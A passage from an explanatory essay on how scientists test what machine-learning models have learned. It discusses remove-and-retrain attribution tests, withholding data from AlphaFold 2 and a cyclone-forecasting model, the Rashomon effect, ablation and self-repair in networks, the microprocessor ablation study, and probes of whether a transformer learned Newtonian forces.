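Researchers also used retraining to check feature attributions. The usual test of an attribution method for images was to blank out the pixels it ranked highest and measure how far the network's accuracy fell. But the blanked-out images are unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy might fall because the images look strange rather than because important information is missing.

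Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a fix called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch.) They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour in every training and test image, then trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

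In the control experiment, a network called ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and a random tenth of the pixels held most of the information the network needed.

The three basic attribution methods tested did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better. The original SmoothGrad also averages noisy estimates but did worse than a single estimate.

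The three basic methods may still have been faithful to the original network. Suppose an attribution method correctly reports that the linear weather model relies entirely on $x_1$. ROAR would remove $x_1$ and retrain the model, and the error would rise by only 0.19. The method would look mediocre even though it was right. Hooker and colleagues knew that the retrained network was a different model and that duplicated information could mask a good ranking. They removed pixels in several steps so that accuracy would drop sharply once the last copy of the information was gone.

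*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported that ROAR results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or attribution method is, and warned against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone. ROAR is now mainly of historical interest. It exposed a real flaw in tests without retraining, but it measured something slightly different from faithfulness.

### Proteins withheld from AlphaFold 2

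Withholding training data has produced more interesting science. Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that their trainable version of AlphaFold 2 matched the original. On nearly 200 test proteins, its average lDDT score was 0.911, against 0.913 for AlphaFold 2. lDDT runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby amino acids. The model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of the training time, so they could do many short runs.

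AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 experimentally determined structures. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained their version of it on random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 protein chains. With 10,000 chains, its accuracy score passed 0.81 after 7,000 training steps, while the version trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With only 1,000 chains, less than 1% of the data, it still reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 when it led the CASP13 contest in 2018, though on different proteins.

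A random sample still contains some of every kind of shape, so they also removed whole families of shapes. Many proteins are built from coils called α-helices and from strands that lie side by side in β-sheets. They trained one model almost entirely on helical proteins and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both models scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain helices and sheets, but the gaps in their training showed in the details. The helix-trained model failed to form proper sheets in a human protein that consists mostly of them, and added a small helix where there shouldn't be one. Variety also mattered more than quantity, since about 6,400 chains drawn from a tenth of the known fold types gave a worse model than 5,000 chains drawn at random.

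These results are strong evidence against the idea that AlphaFold 2's design works only by storing whole folds and looking them up. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that it learns from local patterns instead. This fits the evidence, but several different internal procedures could use local patterns.

Ahdritz and colleagues withheld structures but still gave the model alignments of related proteins, and older methods could extract a good deal of structural information from alignments without training on any known structures. So "1,000 structures" understates how much information the model had. The small models also differ from AlphaFold 2, so findings about them may not apply to it. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that such short runs don't learn the rarer structural elements, or the rough approximation of physical energy that the fully trained model seems to have. A model trained on 132,000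 structures may also have memorised things that a model trained on 1,000 had to infer.

Proteins that switch folds suggest that some memorisation happens. CFold, the version of AlphaFold 2 trained without alternative shapes, still predicted many of them correctly, but *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* explains that these successes involved small or moderate changes. CFold systematically failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was missing from its training set. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts these correctly, which Schafer and Porter attribute to its training set. The same design apparently generalises well across ordinary folds and badly across large switches, so it would be misleading to ask whether AlphaFold 2 generalises without saying to what.

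### Cyclones withheld from a weather model

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran what may be the cleanest retraining experiment in any science so far. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one. They tested whether a weather model could learn from weaker storms how to forecast one much stronger than any in its training data.

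They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then feeds its prediction back in to look further ahead. They built five training sets from weather data for 1979–2015:

- the full record;
- the record without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all Category 3–5 cyclones and 25% of the data;
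- a control of the same reduced size, with moments removed at random but every strong cyclone kept;
- the record without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting values, for 25 networks in all. Training each one took about a week on four high-end graphics processors. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

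The networks trained on the full record forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. The networks with the random control did about as well. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast after a storm had become strong, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They forecast ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks about as well as the other networks, so the standard accuracy scores did not reveal the problem.

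The random control makes this experiment convincing because it rules out the smaller training set as the explanation, and five seeds per set make luck unlikely. Sun and colleagues can therefore claim that training on strong cyclones causes FourCastNet's skill at forecasting Category 5 storms. This finding is about how training affects the model, though, and adds nothing to our understanding of what makes a cyclone strengthen.

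More surprisingly, in the regional experiments, networks trained without strong storms in one ocean basin could still forecast some of them there, presumably because they had learned from storms in other basins. For three of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. The training set with no strong tropical cyclones still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to physics, since heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts drive the storms outside the tropics.

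A further check suggests that the network had not learned the physics of tropical cyclones. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the surface, the wind speed and the pressure gradient roughly balance in a known way. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the forecasts broke this balance, and the fully trained networks followed it no more closely than those trained without strong cyclones. A model can therefore forecast intensity much better without following the physics more closely.

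The experiment covered one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues predict that other AI weather models have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, whose forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 gave at least a day's more warning on average than leading operational models at the same accuracy. Its training data include a global database of past cyclones, so these results don't show whether it could forecast a storm stronger than any of them.

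### Many good models, different reasons

So far the retrained models have differed in how well they predict. The main difficulty for retraining arises when they predict equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well while giving different accounts of it. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Later researchers defined the Rashomon set as every model $M$ whose error $L(M)$ is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model $M^*$:

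$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{M : L(M)\le L(M^*)+\epsilon\}$$

This could easily happen with the weather stations. If their correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, a model that used only $x_2$ would have an error just 0.02 above the best. A scientist who ignored differences that small would have to accept a model that used only the first station, another that used only the second, and every weighted average of the two.

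Changing only the random seed can produce models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting values, the order of their data or their dropout. Changing the starting values often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases, so the number of accurate networks doesn't show how much they differ. On tabular data, they also tended to agree least about which features mattered.

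Changing the model class can make the disagreement worse. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets with three seeds each. Four of the five combine many decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, adds up a weighted score for each feature. Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases where all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of them, and compared the models' SHAP scores in pairs. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the models disagreed substantially, meaning that their feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1).

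One of the datasets concerns COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A tree model called XGBoost and a logistic regression both rated one defendant high-risk, but XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%), while logistic regression gave the most to age (42%). A criminologist looking for a hypothesis about reoffending would get a different one from each model.

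The 93,510 comparisons are not all independent, because they come from 360 trained models. These models form 720 pairs that share a dataset and seed, and each pair was compared on many cases. The rate ranged from about 12% on a banknote dataset with four features to 61% on a text dataset with 856.

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem to explain why tree models agree with each other more than they agree with linear ones. It applies when the true relationship contains at least one interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, a year of experience might raise someone's pay more if they also have a degree. Formally, the second derivative $\partial^2 f^*/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ of the true function $f^*$ is nonzero somewhere for some pair of features $i$ and $j$. In a linear model, the SHAP score of a feature is its weight times its distance from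 its average, so the values of other features can't affect it, as they can in a tree model. According to the theorem, the gap in agreement persists however much data there is, and vanishes if there are no interactions or if both model classes can represent the same functions.

Thackshanaramana says that virtually every real table of data with correlated features meets this condition. That claim seems too strong, because features can be correlated without interacting. The two weather stations, for example, have a correlation of 0.9 but don't interact.

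A more serious limit is that the models agreed only on a yes-or-no label, so one might have put the probability at 51% and another at 99%. Logistic regression was also less accurate overall, at 79% against about 82% to 83% for the tree models. Thackshanaramana's proof relies on SHAP scores depending only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data, so two models with identical outputs for every possible input would get identical scores. The 35.4% therefore comes from models that compute different functions but agree on a label. A scientist could detect much of the difference by comparing their full outputs, without examining the inner workings of either model.

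The evidence that the model class drives the disagreement is also mixed. In a controlled comparison, pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases. But the seed has almost no effect under XGBoost's default settings, so the two runs probably produced the same model. Neural networks, which do depend on their seeds, disagreed substantially with each other in 34.4% of cases, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain this. The main study covers only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data. With a different attribution method, LIME, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear agreement shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

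### When retrained models agree

A defender of retraining can argue that the Rashomon effect makes agreement informative, because equally good models often disagree. A feature that ranks as most important across many seeds and several model classes probably reflects a pattern in the data rather than an accident of one model. Disagreements are useful too, because each one gives a scientist rival hypotheses to test.

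Thackshanaramana's results give this reply some support. When four of the models had an average rank correlation above 0.7 on a case, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same datasets as the results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models or their explanations aren't independent. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict the quality of red wines and kept the 27 whose error was within 15% of the best. When they explained the predictions with LIME, the most important feature was the same across all 27 models for practically every wine. With SHAP, about 12% of the comparisons between models showed a disagreement. Spieker and colleagues don't know whether one feature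 really dominates or whether LIME tends to make different models look alike. All 27 models were combinations of decision trees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if linear models and neural networks had agreed too.

Disagreement can mislead in the same way. When SHAP ranked different features highest for two wine models, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. In 66% of these cases, it wasn't, which suggests that some of the apparent Rashomon effect comes from the attribution method.

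More varied models and better attribution methods would help with all of this, but every retrained model still learns from the same data. Suppose nobody had recorded the first weather station's readings. Retraining with any seed or model class would then correctly identify $x_2$ as the predictor of $y$. But changing $x_2$ in an experiment would not change $y$ unless $x_2$ also influences $x_1$.

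## What does ablation show?

Engineers and interpretability researchers use the word "ablation" for different experiments. To justify a design, engineers train a new network without one component and compare its accuracy with the original's. To study a trained network, interpretability researchers switch off part of it and leave the other parameters unchanged. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, point out that the engineers' version is closer to a search over designs than to ablation in neuroscience, where researchers cut away part of a brain to find out what it did.

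Removing part of a network can give very different results depending on whether the network is then trained further, because further training can make up for the missing part. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports removing up to 80% of the filters in one layer and recovering most of the lost accuracy with a single episode of further training.

### AlphaFold 2 without some of its components

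Jumper and colleagues ran the engineers' kind of ablation on AlphaFold 2. They trained versions of the network that each lacked something, then tested them on 87 protein domains from CASP14 and on 2,261 newer protein chains with few similar structures in the database. They compared each version with the average of three full networks trained from different seeds.

The developers concluded that a variety of mechanisms contribute to the network's accuracy. For example, a network with only one of the two forms of triangular update still produces highly accurate structures, but a network with both does better. Training on the network's own predictions also helped considerably. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of those and real structures.

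The most surprising result concerned invariant point attention, the component that works directly on a three-dimensional structure and treats it the same way however it is turned. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper, discusses this result in a 2021 blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. Without invariant point attention, the network did almost as well as the full version, but it still had recycling, which feeds the predicted structure back through the whole network up to three more times. When the developers removed both, accuracy dropped considerably. Both components refine a draft structure, which is probably why one could partly make up for the loss of the other.

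AlQuraishi also says that removing recycling alone made almost no difference. A reader disputed this in the comments, and Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy. It's therefore safer to say that recycling can compensate for the removal of invariant point attention than to say the reverse.

These results are useful to anyone designing the next network. They are less informative about the finished AlphaFold 2, which was never trained to produce coordinates without invariant point attention and might do badly if someone switched that component off.

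Ablating AlphaFold 2 reveals little about how proteins fold. AlQuraishi suspects that when the alignment contains few related proteins, the later parts of the network apply general knowledge of physics. The version without recycling and invariant point attention did much worse on such proteins. That result fits his idea, but it would also fit if the network needed more passes to extract evolutionary information from so few sequences. And a real protein folds without using an alignment of its relatives, so removing the components that process one can't reveal which physical steps the chain goes through.

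### Switching off part of a finished model

Someone who ablates a finished network first has to choose the part, which could be a single artificial neuron, a connection or a whole layer. They also have to choose what to put in its place, because the later layers still need some number to work with. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes three common choices:

- Zero is the simplest, but it can push the network into a state far from any it normally reaches.
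- The part's average activity over many inputs is often milder. But the part may never take its average value, just as the average of the points on a circle is the centre, which isn't on the circle.
- The part's activity on another input is a value that it really does take, but researchers need suitable pairs of inputs.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablate with the constant that harms the model's performance least. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes finding this constant by starting from the average and adjusting it step by step to reduce the error, much as in training.

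Finally, the researcher chooses which output to measure and on which inputs. If $f$ is the intact model and $f_{A\leftarrow a}$ is the same model with part $A$ replaced by the value $a$, the ablation effect is the difference in expected loss:

$$\Delta(A,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_{A\leftarrow a}(x),\,y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(x),\,y)\bigr]$$

These choices substantially change the measured effect in the nine-parameter network from the beginning. The network computes $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, where $h_2$ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose all four possible inputs are equally likely and the loss is the squared error. Replacing $h_2$ with zero changes the output only when both inputs are 1, from 0 to 2, so the ablation effect is $4/4 = 1$. Replacing it with its average, 0.25, changes every output and gives an effect of 0.75. Replacing it with its value on a randomly chosen input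 gives an effect of 1.5 on average. If the researcher never tests the case where both inputs are 1, $h_2$ is always 0 and all three methods give an effect of 0.

An average can also hide large effects. When Jumper and colleagues removed one of AlphaFold 2's sequence databases, average accuracy dropped only slightly, but accuracy for a few proteins changed by more than 20 points.

PaperNotes' *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* summarises an experiment in which researchers skipped operations inside the trained network. Skipping the operation that compares one position across related proteins changed the predictions most, while skipping triangular attention had a negligible effect on the typical protein. This agrees with what Jumper and colleagues found by retraining. However, the researchers tested only the 154 proteins that remained after they excluded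 those the intact network predicted poorly, and predictions for the excluded proteins might depend most on triangular attention.

### Redundancy, compensation and unnatural states

Suppose a network's output is $\max(a, b)$, and parts $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Setting either part to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

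Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that in the 2019 experiments, removing two units together did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Researchers can look for such effects by testing combinations, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

In the $\max(a, b)$ example, removing $a$ doesn't change what $b$ does. Sometimes, though, ablating one part does change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the compensation doesn't require training with missing units.

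One cause of this compensation is layer normalisation, which many networks use to rescale activity to a standard size. If an ablation makes the total activity smaller, normalisation scales up whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolated this effect by ablating part of a small model's last attention layer, where nothing else could have responded. They found that compensation in general was too noisy to summarise well in one number. They studied language models, but AlphaFold 2 also uses layer normalisation extensively.

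Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair isn't. In a simple example, one part adds 1 to the output and a later part subtracts 40% of whatever the earlier part adds, so the output is 0.6. Removing the earlier part also removes the subtraction, so the later part's contribution rises from −0.4 to 0. A researcher might think the later part had compensated for the loss, although its rule never changed. The output falls by 0.6, which is the correct total effect of the earlier part but less than the 1 it adds directly.

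To test this, Ahmad and colleagues took four language models that judge whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect. They gradually reduced the true-or-false signal in these neurons and measured how later components responded. If a component switches on in an emergency, its response should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 later components tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

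This is good evidence that standing opposition exists and that a single ablation can't distinguish it from repair, but it doesn't yet show that all compensation works this way. The researchers chose the 81 components because their outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. The straight-line rule also held only within the normal range of activity, and the response levelled off when they pushed the signal further.

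Hooker and Mentch's warning about shuffled features also applies to ablation inside a network, because the replacement value can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Even a value taken from another input may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activity. A large ablation effect might then show only that the network performs badly in such states.

### Networks with a known mechanism

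It's easier to find out how often such problems mislead researchers when a network's mechanism is already known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten small networks from InterpBench, a benchmark that supplies the computation each network carries out. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections thought to do a particular job. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking how closely the outputs still match those of the intact network. They often call this score "faithfulness", but it's an ablation score, and a circuit could do well on it without being a faithful explanation.

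Geng and colleagues edited the known circuits to make alternatives of the same size. They then compared circuits in pairs, asking whether the ablation score ever preferred the one that reproduced fewer of the intact network's answers on new inputs. It did, and how often depended heavily on the replacement value:

| Replacement | Pairs where the score preferred the worse circuit | Range across the ten networks | Median loss in matching answers |
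|---|---|---|---|
| Value from another input | 3% | 0.7–16.3% | 0.5 points |
| Average | 6% | 1.1–21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Zero | 33% | 8.4–70.2% | 13.7 points |

These figures compare the edited circuits with each other, but some mistakes involved the known circuit. In one network, when the replacement was zero, the score favoured the worse circuit in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. In those cases, the worse circuit matched an average of 61 percentage points fewer answers than the better one.

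The comparison is somewhat biased against replacing values with zero or the average. To count matching answers, Geng and colleagues also had to replace everything outside the circuit, and they always used values from other inputs, so the 33% partly measures disagreement between two kinds of ablation. Still, the known circuits matched 97% to 100% of the answers, and circuits generally did worse as the edits grew, so counting matches tracks the known mechanism fairly well. Most mistakes were small when the replacement came from another input.

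Geng and colleagues also tested whether unnatural states caused the mistakes. For 100 mistakes, from these networks and from ordinary language models, they restored the intact network's signals in some of the places where they had replaced them. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per case, which gave them many chances to find a reversal, but they counted one only if it also held on inputs they hadn't used in the search.

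*CircuitKIT* (2026) shows a worse failure on a language model, GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads responsible, which are components that move information between words. Of six automated methods for finding circuits, one got a perfect ablation score with none of those heads among its top-ranked components. Another found two thirds of them and scored only 0.217 out of 1.

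This comparison covers one task and one seed, and the accepted answer comes from human analysis, so it's less certain than a mechanism that somebody built in. Redundancy might also allow a different set of heads to perform the task. But a scientist who saw only the ablation scores would have picked the circuit that had nothing in common with the accepted one.

### Disabling a microprocessor one transistor at a time

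The best-known test of ablation against a known design used a microprocessor rather than a neural network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run video games.

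Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still get as far as drawing the game's first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one.)

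Some of the 186 transistors were probably needed only by Donkey Kong because it used an operation before its first frame that the other games didn't. This is more likely than the transistors being specialized for Donkey Kong, since the chip is older than all three games and its transistors carry out simple functions such as adding two binary digits.

The 1,565 transistors with no effect are just as easy to misread, since the designers are unlikely to have included that many without a purpose. Some may matter only later in a game. Others may already have been on when they were needed, so forcing them on changed nothing.

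Jonas and Kording could compare these results with what engineering students learn about such chips. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers accordingly. Its adders are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. The list of transistors that caused failures when disabled contains almost none of this. Jonas and Kording doubt that disabling larger pieces would have helped much, because knowing where a function is located is only a first step towards knowing how it works.

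The test was crude. Booting a game involves many operations at once, and checking only whether the first frame appears reveals very little about what went wrong. Ablation might have done better with a narrower task and a more detailed output, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. They add that it is extremely hard to find behaviours that use only one function of a brain. Researchers can choose a neural network's inputs much more freely.

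### What positive and null results support

If replacing a part's activity changes the model's output, this supports the causal claim that the part affects that output, for that replacement and those inputs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the part's activity and the output, because the researcher intervened on the part. The claim is more convincing if other replacement values also produce the effect, since the effect is then less likely to result from putting the model in an unnatural state. But the result does not show what the part computes, or whether that corresponds to anything in the world.

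A null result supports the claim that the rest of the model was enough to keep the output the same under those conditions. Sometimes this is what a scientist wants to know. If a weather model does equally well when one sensor's reading is replaced by its average, a forecaster has a reason to keep using the model when that sensor fails. The result doesn't show that the model ignores the sensor, because another input may carry the same information, and it certainly doesn't show that what the sensor measures has no influence on the weather.

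Jonas and Kording's experiment shows that a long list of ablation results can explain little when nobody has proposed beforehand what any part might do. They deliberately started without an account of the chip, so no result could have contradicted one. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that the results would have meant more if they had controlled the code it was running.

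Suppose they had guessed that a certain group of transistors carries a 1 from the lowest binary digit to the next. They could have disabled those transistors and had the chip do two sums. In binary, 1 + 2 needs no carry, so the chip should still answer 3, but 1 + 1 needs one, so the chip should answer 0 instead of 2. If the transistors merely kept the chip running, both sums should fail. Answers of 3 and 0 would therefore support a specific claim about what these transistors do, whereas the 3,510 ablation results they collected did not support such a claim about any transistor on the chip.

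The experiment therefore counts much more against ablation alone than against ablation guided by a hypothesis. But the hypothesis is hard to get. Jonas and Kording think people can guess their way to the right model of a simple system, but that for a complicated one the guessing may never converge. The guess about carrying comes from knowing how people build computers. For a learned model of proteins or storms, the hypothesis would have to come from biochemistry or meteorology, and the network's parts may not correspond to the concepts of either field.

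## How can a scientist test what a model has learned?

The test of the chip's carry would work because two guesses about the same transistors lead to different sums. Scientists can test a whole model in much the same way, by using inputs or tasks on which a model that had learned the mechanism would behave differently from one that succeeds for some other reason. They also need a baseline, such as an untrained network, to tell whether a score is good.

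Ordinary test data rarely show whether a model learned the mechanism or a shortcut, because a model can do well on them either way. So Schafer and Porter looked at proteins whose second shape was not in CFold's training data.

### Predicting orbits and predicting forces

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict where a planet would be, but not explain why it went there. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to much else. The force between a sun and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, a distance $r$ apart, is

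$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. A model that predicts planets accurately might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so that each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens. The full dataset had 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next token.

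The predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. But planets don't move far between observations, so even a rule that repeats the planet's last position would have an $R^2$ of about 0.998, measured against the average position on each orbit. Comparing the transformer with that rule gives better evidence of how well it predicts. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the rule's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

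The transformer could succeed at this under either account, so Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task, predicting force. Newton's law gives force as a simple function of the masses and positions. A network that already works with those quantities should learn to predict force from a few examples, whereas a network that only knows how to continue curves would have to start almost from scratch. They fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further) on the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

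The baseline was an "oracle", a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It got the forces right with a very simple method, predicting from the two most similar examples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a model that had the right quantities.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems, then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

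Vafa and colleagues may be reading too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples were random draws from one pool of test points, so the search should have found the same formula each time if the network had any simple and consistent rule for force. The differing formulas are therefore good evidence that the transformer had no simple force law. But a symbolic search always returns a formula, and returns an odd one if no short formula fits, so the differences are weak evidence that the transformer had five laws.

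A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a network that sees only positions can't work that mass out, while the oracle was given it. This could make the comparison unfair, but Vafa and colleagues address the problem in three ways. In the solar system experiment, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger experiment, they included two true force values from every test system in the training data, so only the effect of distance was left to learn. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly pulls on the other. Symbolic regression then gave $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

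### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail on it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test. It is based on a learning system's *inductive bias*, the kind of function the system tends to learn when several fit the data. Many functions fit any small dataset, so the one a network learns is evidence of its inductive bias.

The test is easiest to follow on a toy problem they also used. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right, moves left or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. If a network that has learned to predict such sequences keeps track of the position, it should treat these two alike in any new task that depends on position. The procedure is:

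1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 sequences according to where they end, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's answers for sequences it has not seen.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels, then check how often two sequences that end in the same place get the same answer, and how often two that end in different places get different answers.

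In symbols, $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to (here, the position) and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the network's answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)\ne\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\bigr],$$

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 would treat equal states alike perfectly while telling none of them apart.

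For orbits, the state is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are random linear functions of it. Exact matches no longer make sense, so the probe measures how close two answers are, averaged over the datasets:

$$\hat I(x,x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(\hat m_D(x)-\hat m_D(x')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A value near zero means that the network nearly always gives $x$ and $x'$ similar answers. The same calculation for the oracle gives $I^*(x,x')$. The probe then takes all pairs for which the oracle's value lies in some narrow range, from $\underline{s}$ to $\overline{s}$, and averages the network's values for those pairs:

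$$\mathrm{IB}(\underline{s},\overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat I(x,x') \,\big|\, \underline{s}\le I^*(x,x')\le \overline{s}\bigr].$$

If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the averages match the oracle's values, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line at 45 degrees. The transformer's plot was far from that line. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

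Results from the board game Othello suggest that a low score on the probe doesn't mean a model has learned nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, after which it almost always chose a legal move. They then ran the probe with the layout of the board as the state, and compared the trained transformer with an untrained one. The trained network scored no higher on either measure: 0.703 against 0.708 for treating identical boards alike, and 0.624 against 0.843 for telling different boards apart. But when they fine-tuned both networks on a larger dataset to say which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training had clearly taught the network something useful about boards. The probe shows only that the network doesn't rely on the board when it learns from 100 arbitrary labels.

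Vafa and colleagues also guessed that the network relies on which next moves are legal. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. If the guess is right, the network should confuse such boards more often than other pairs. It did, scoring 0.458 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. This test was possible only because someone had already thought of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can compare a network with a proposed account of the world but can't discover which account the network follows.

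### A model that learned ellipses and a model that learned forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit transformer failed because of how its designers had set it up. (Ziming Liu, who led this work, is not the Liu who probed ESMFold.)

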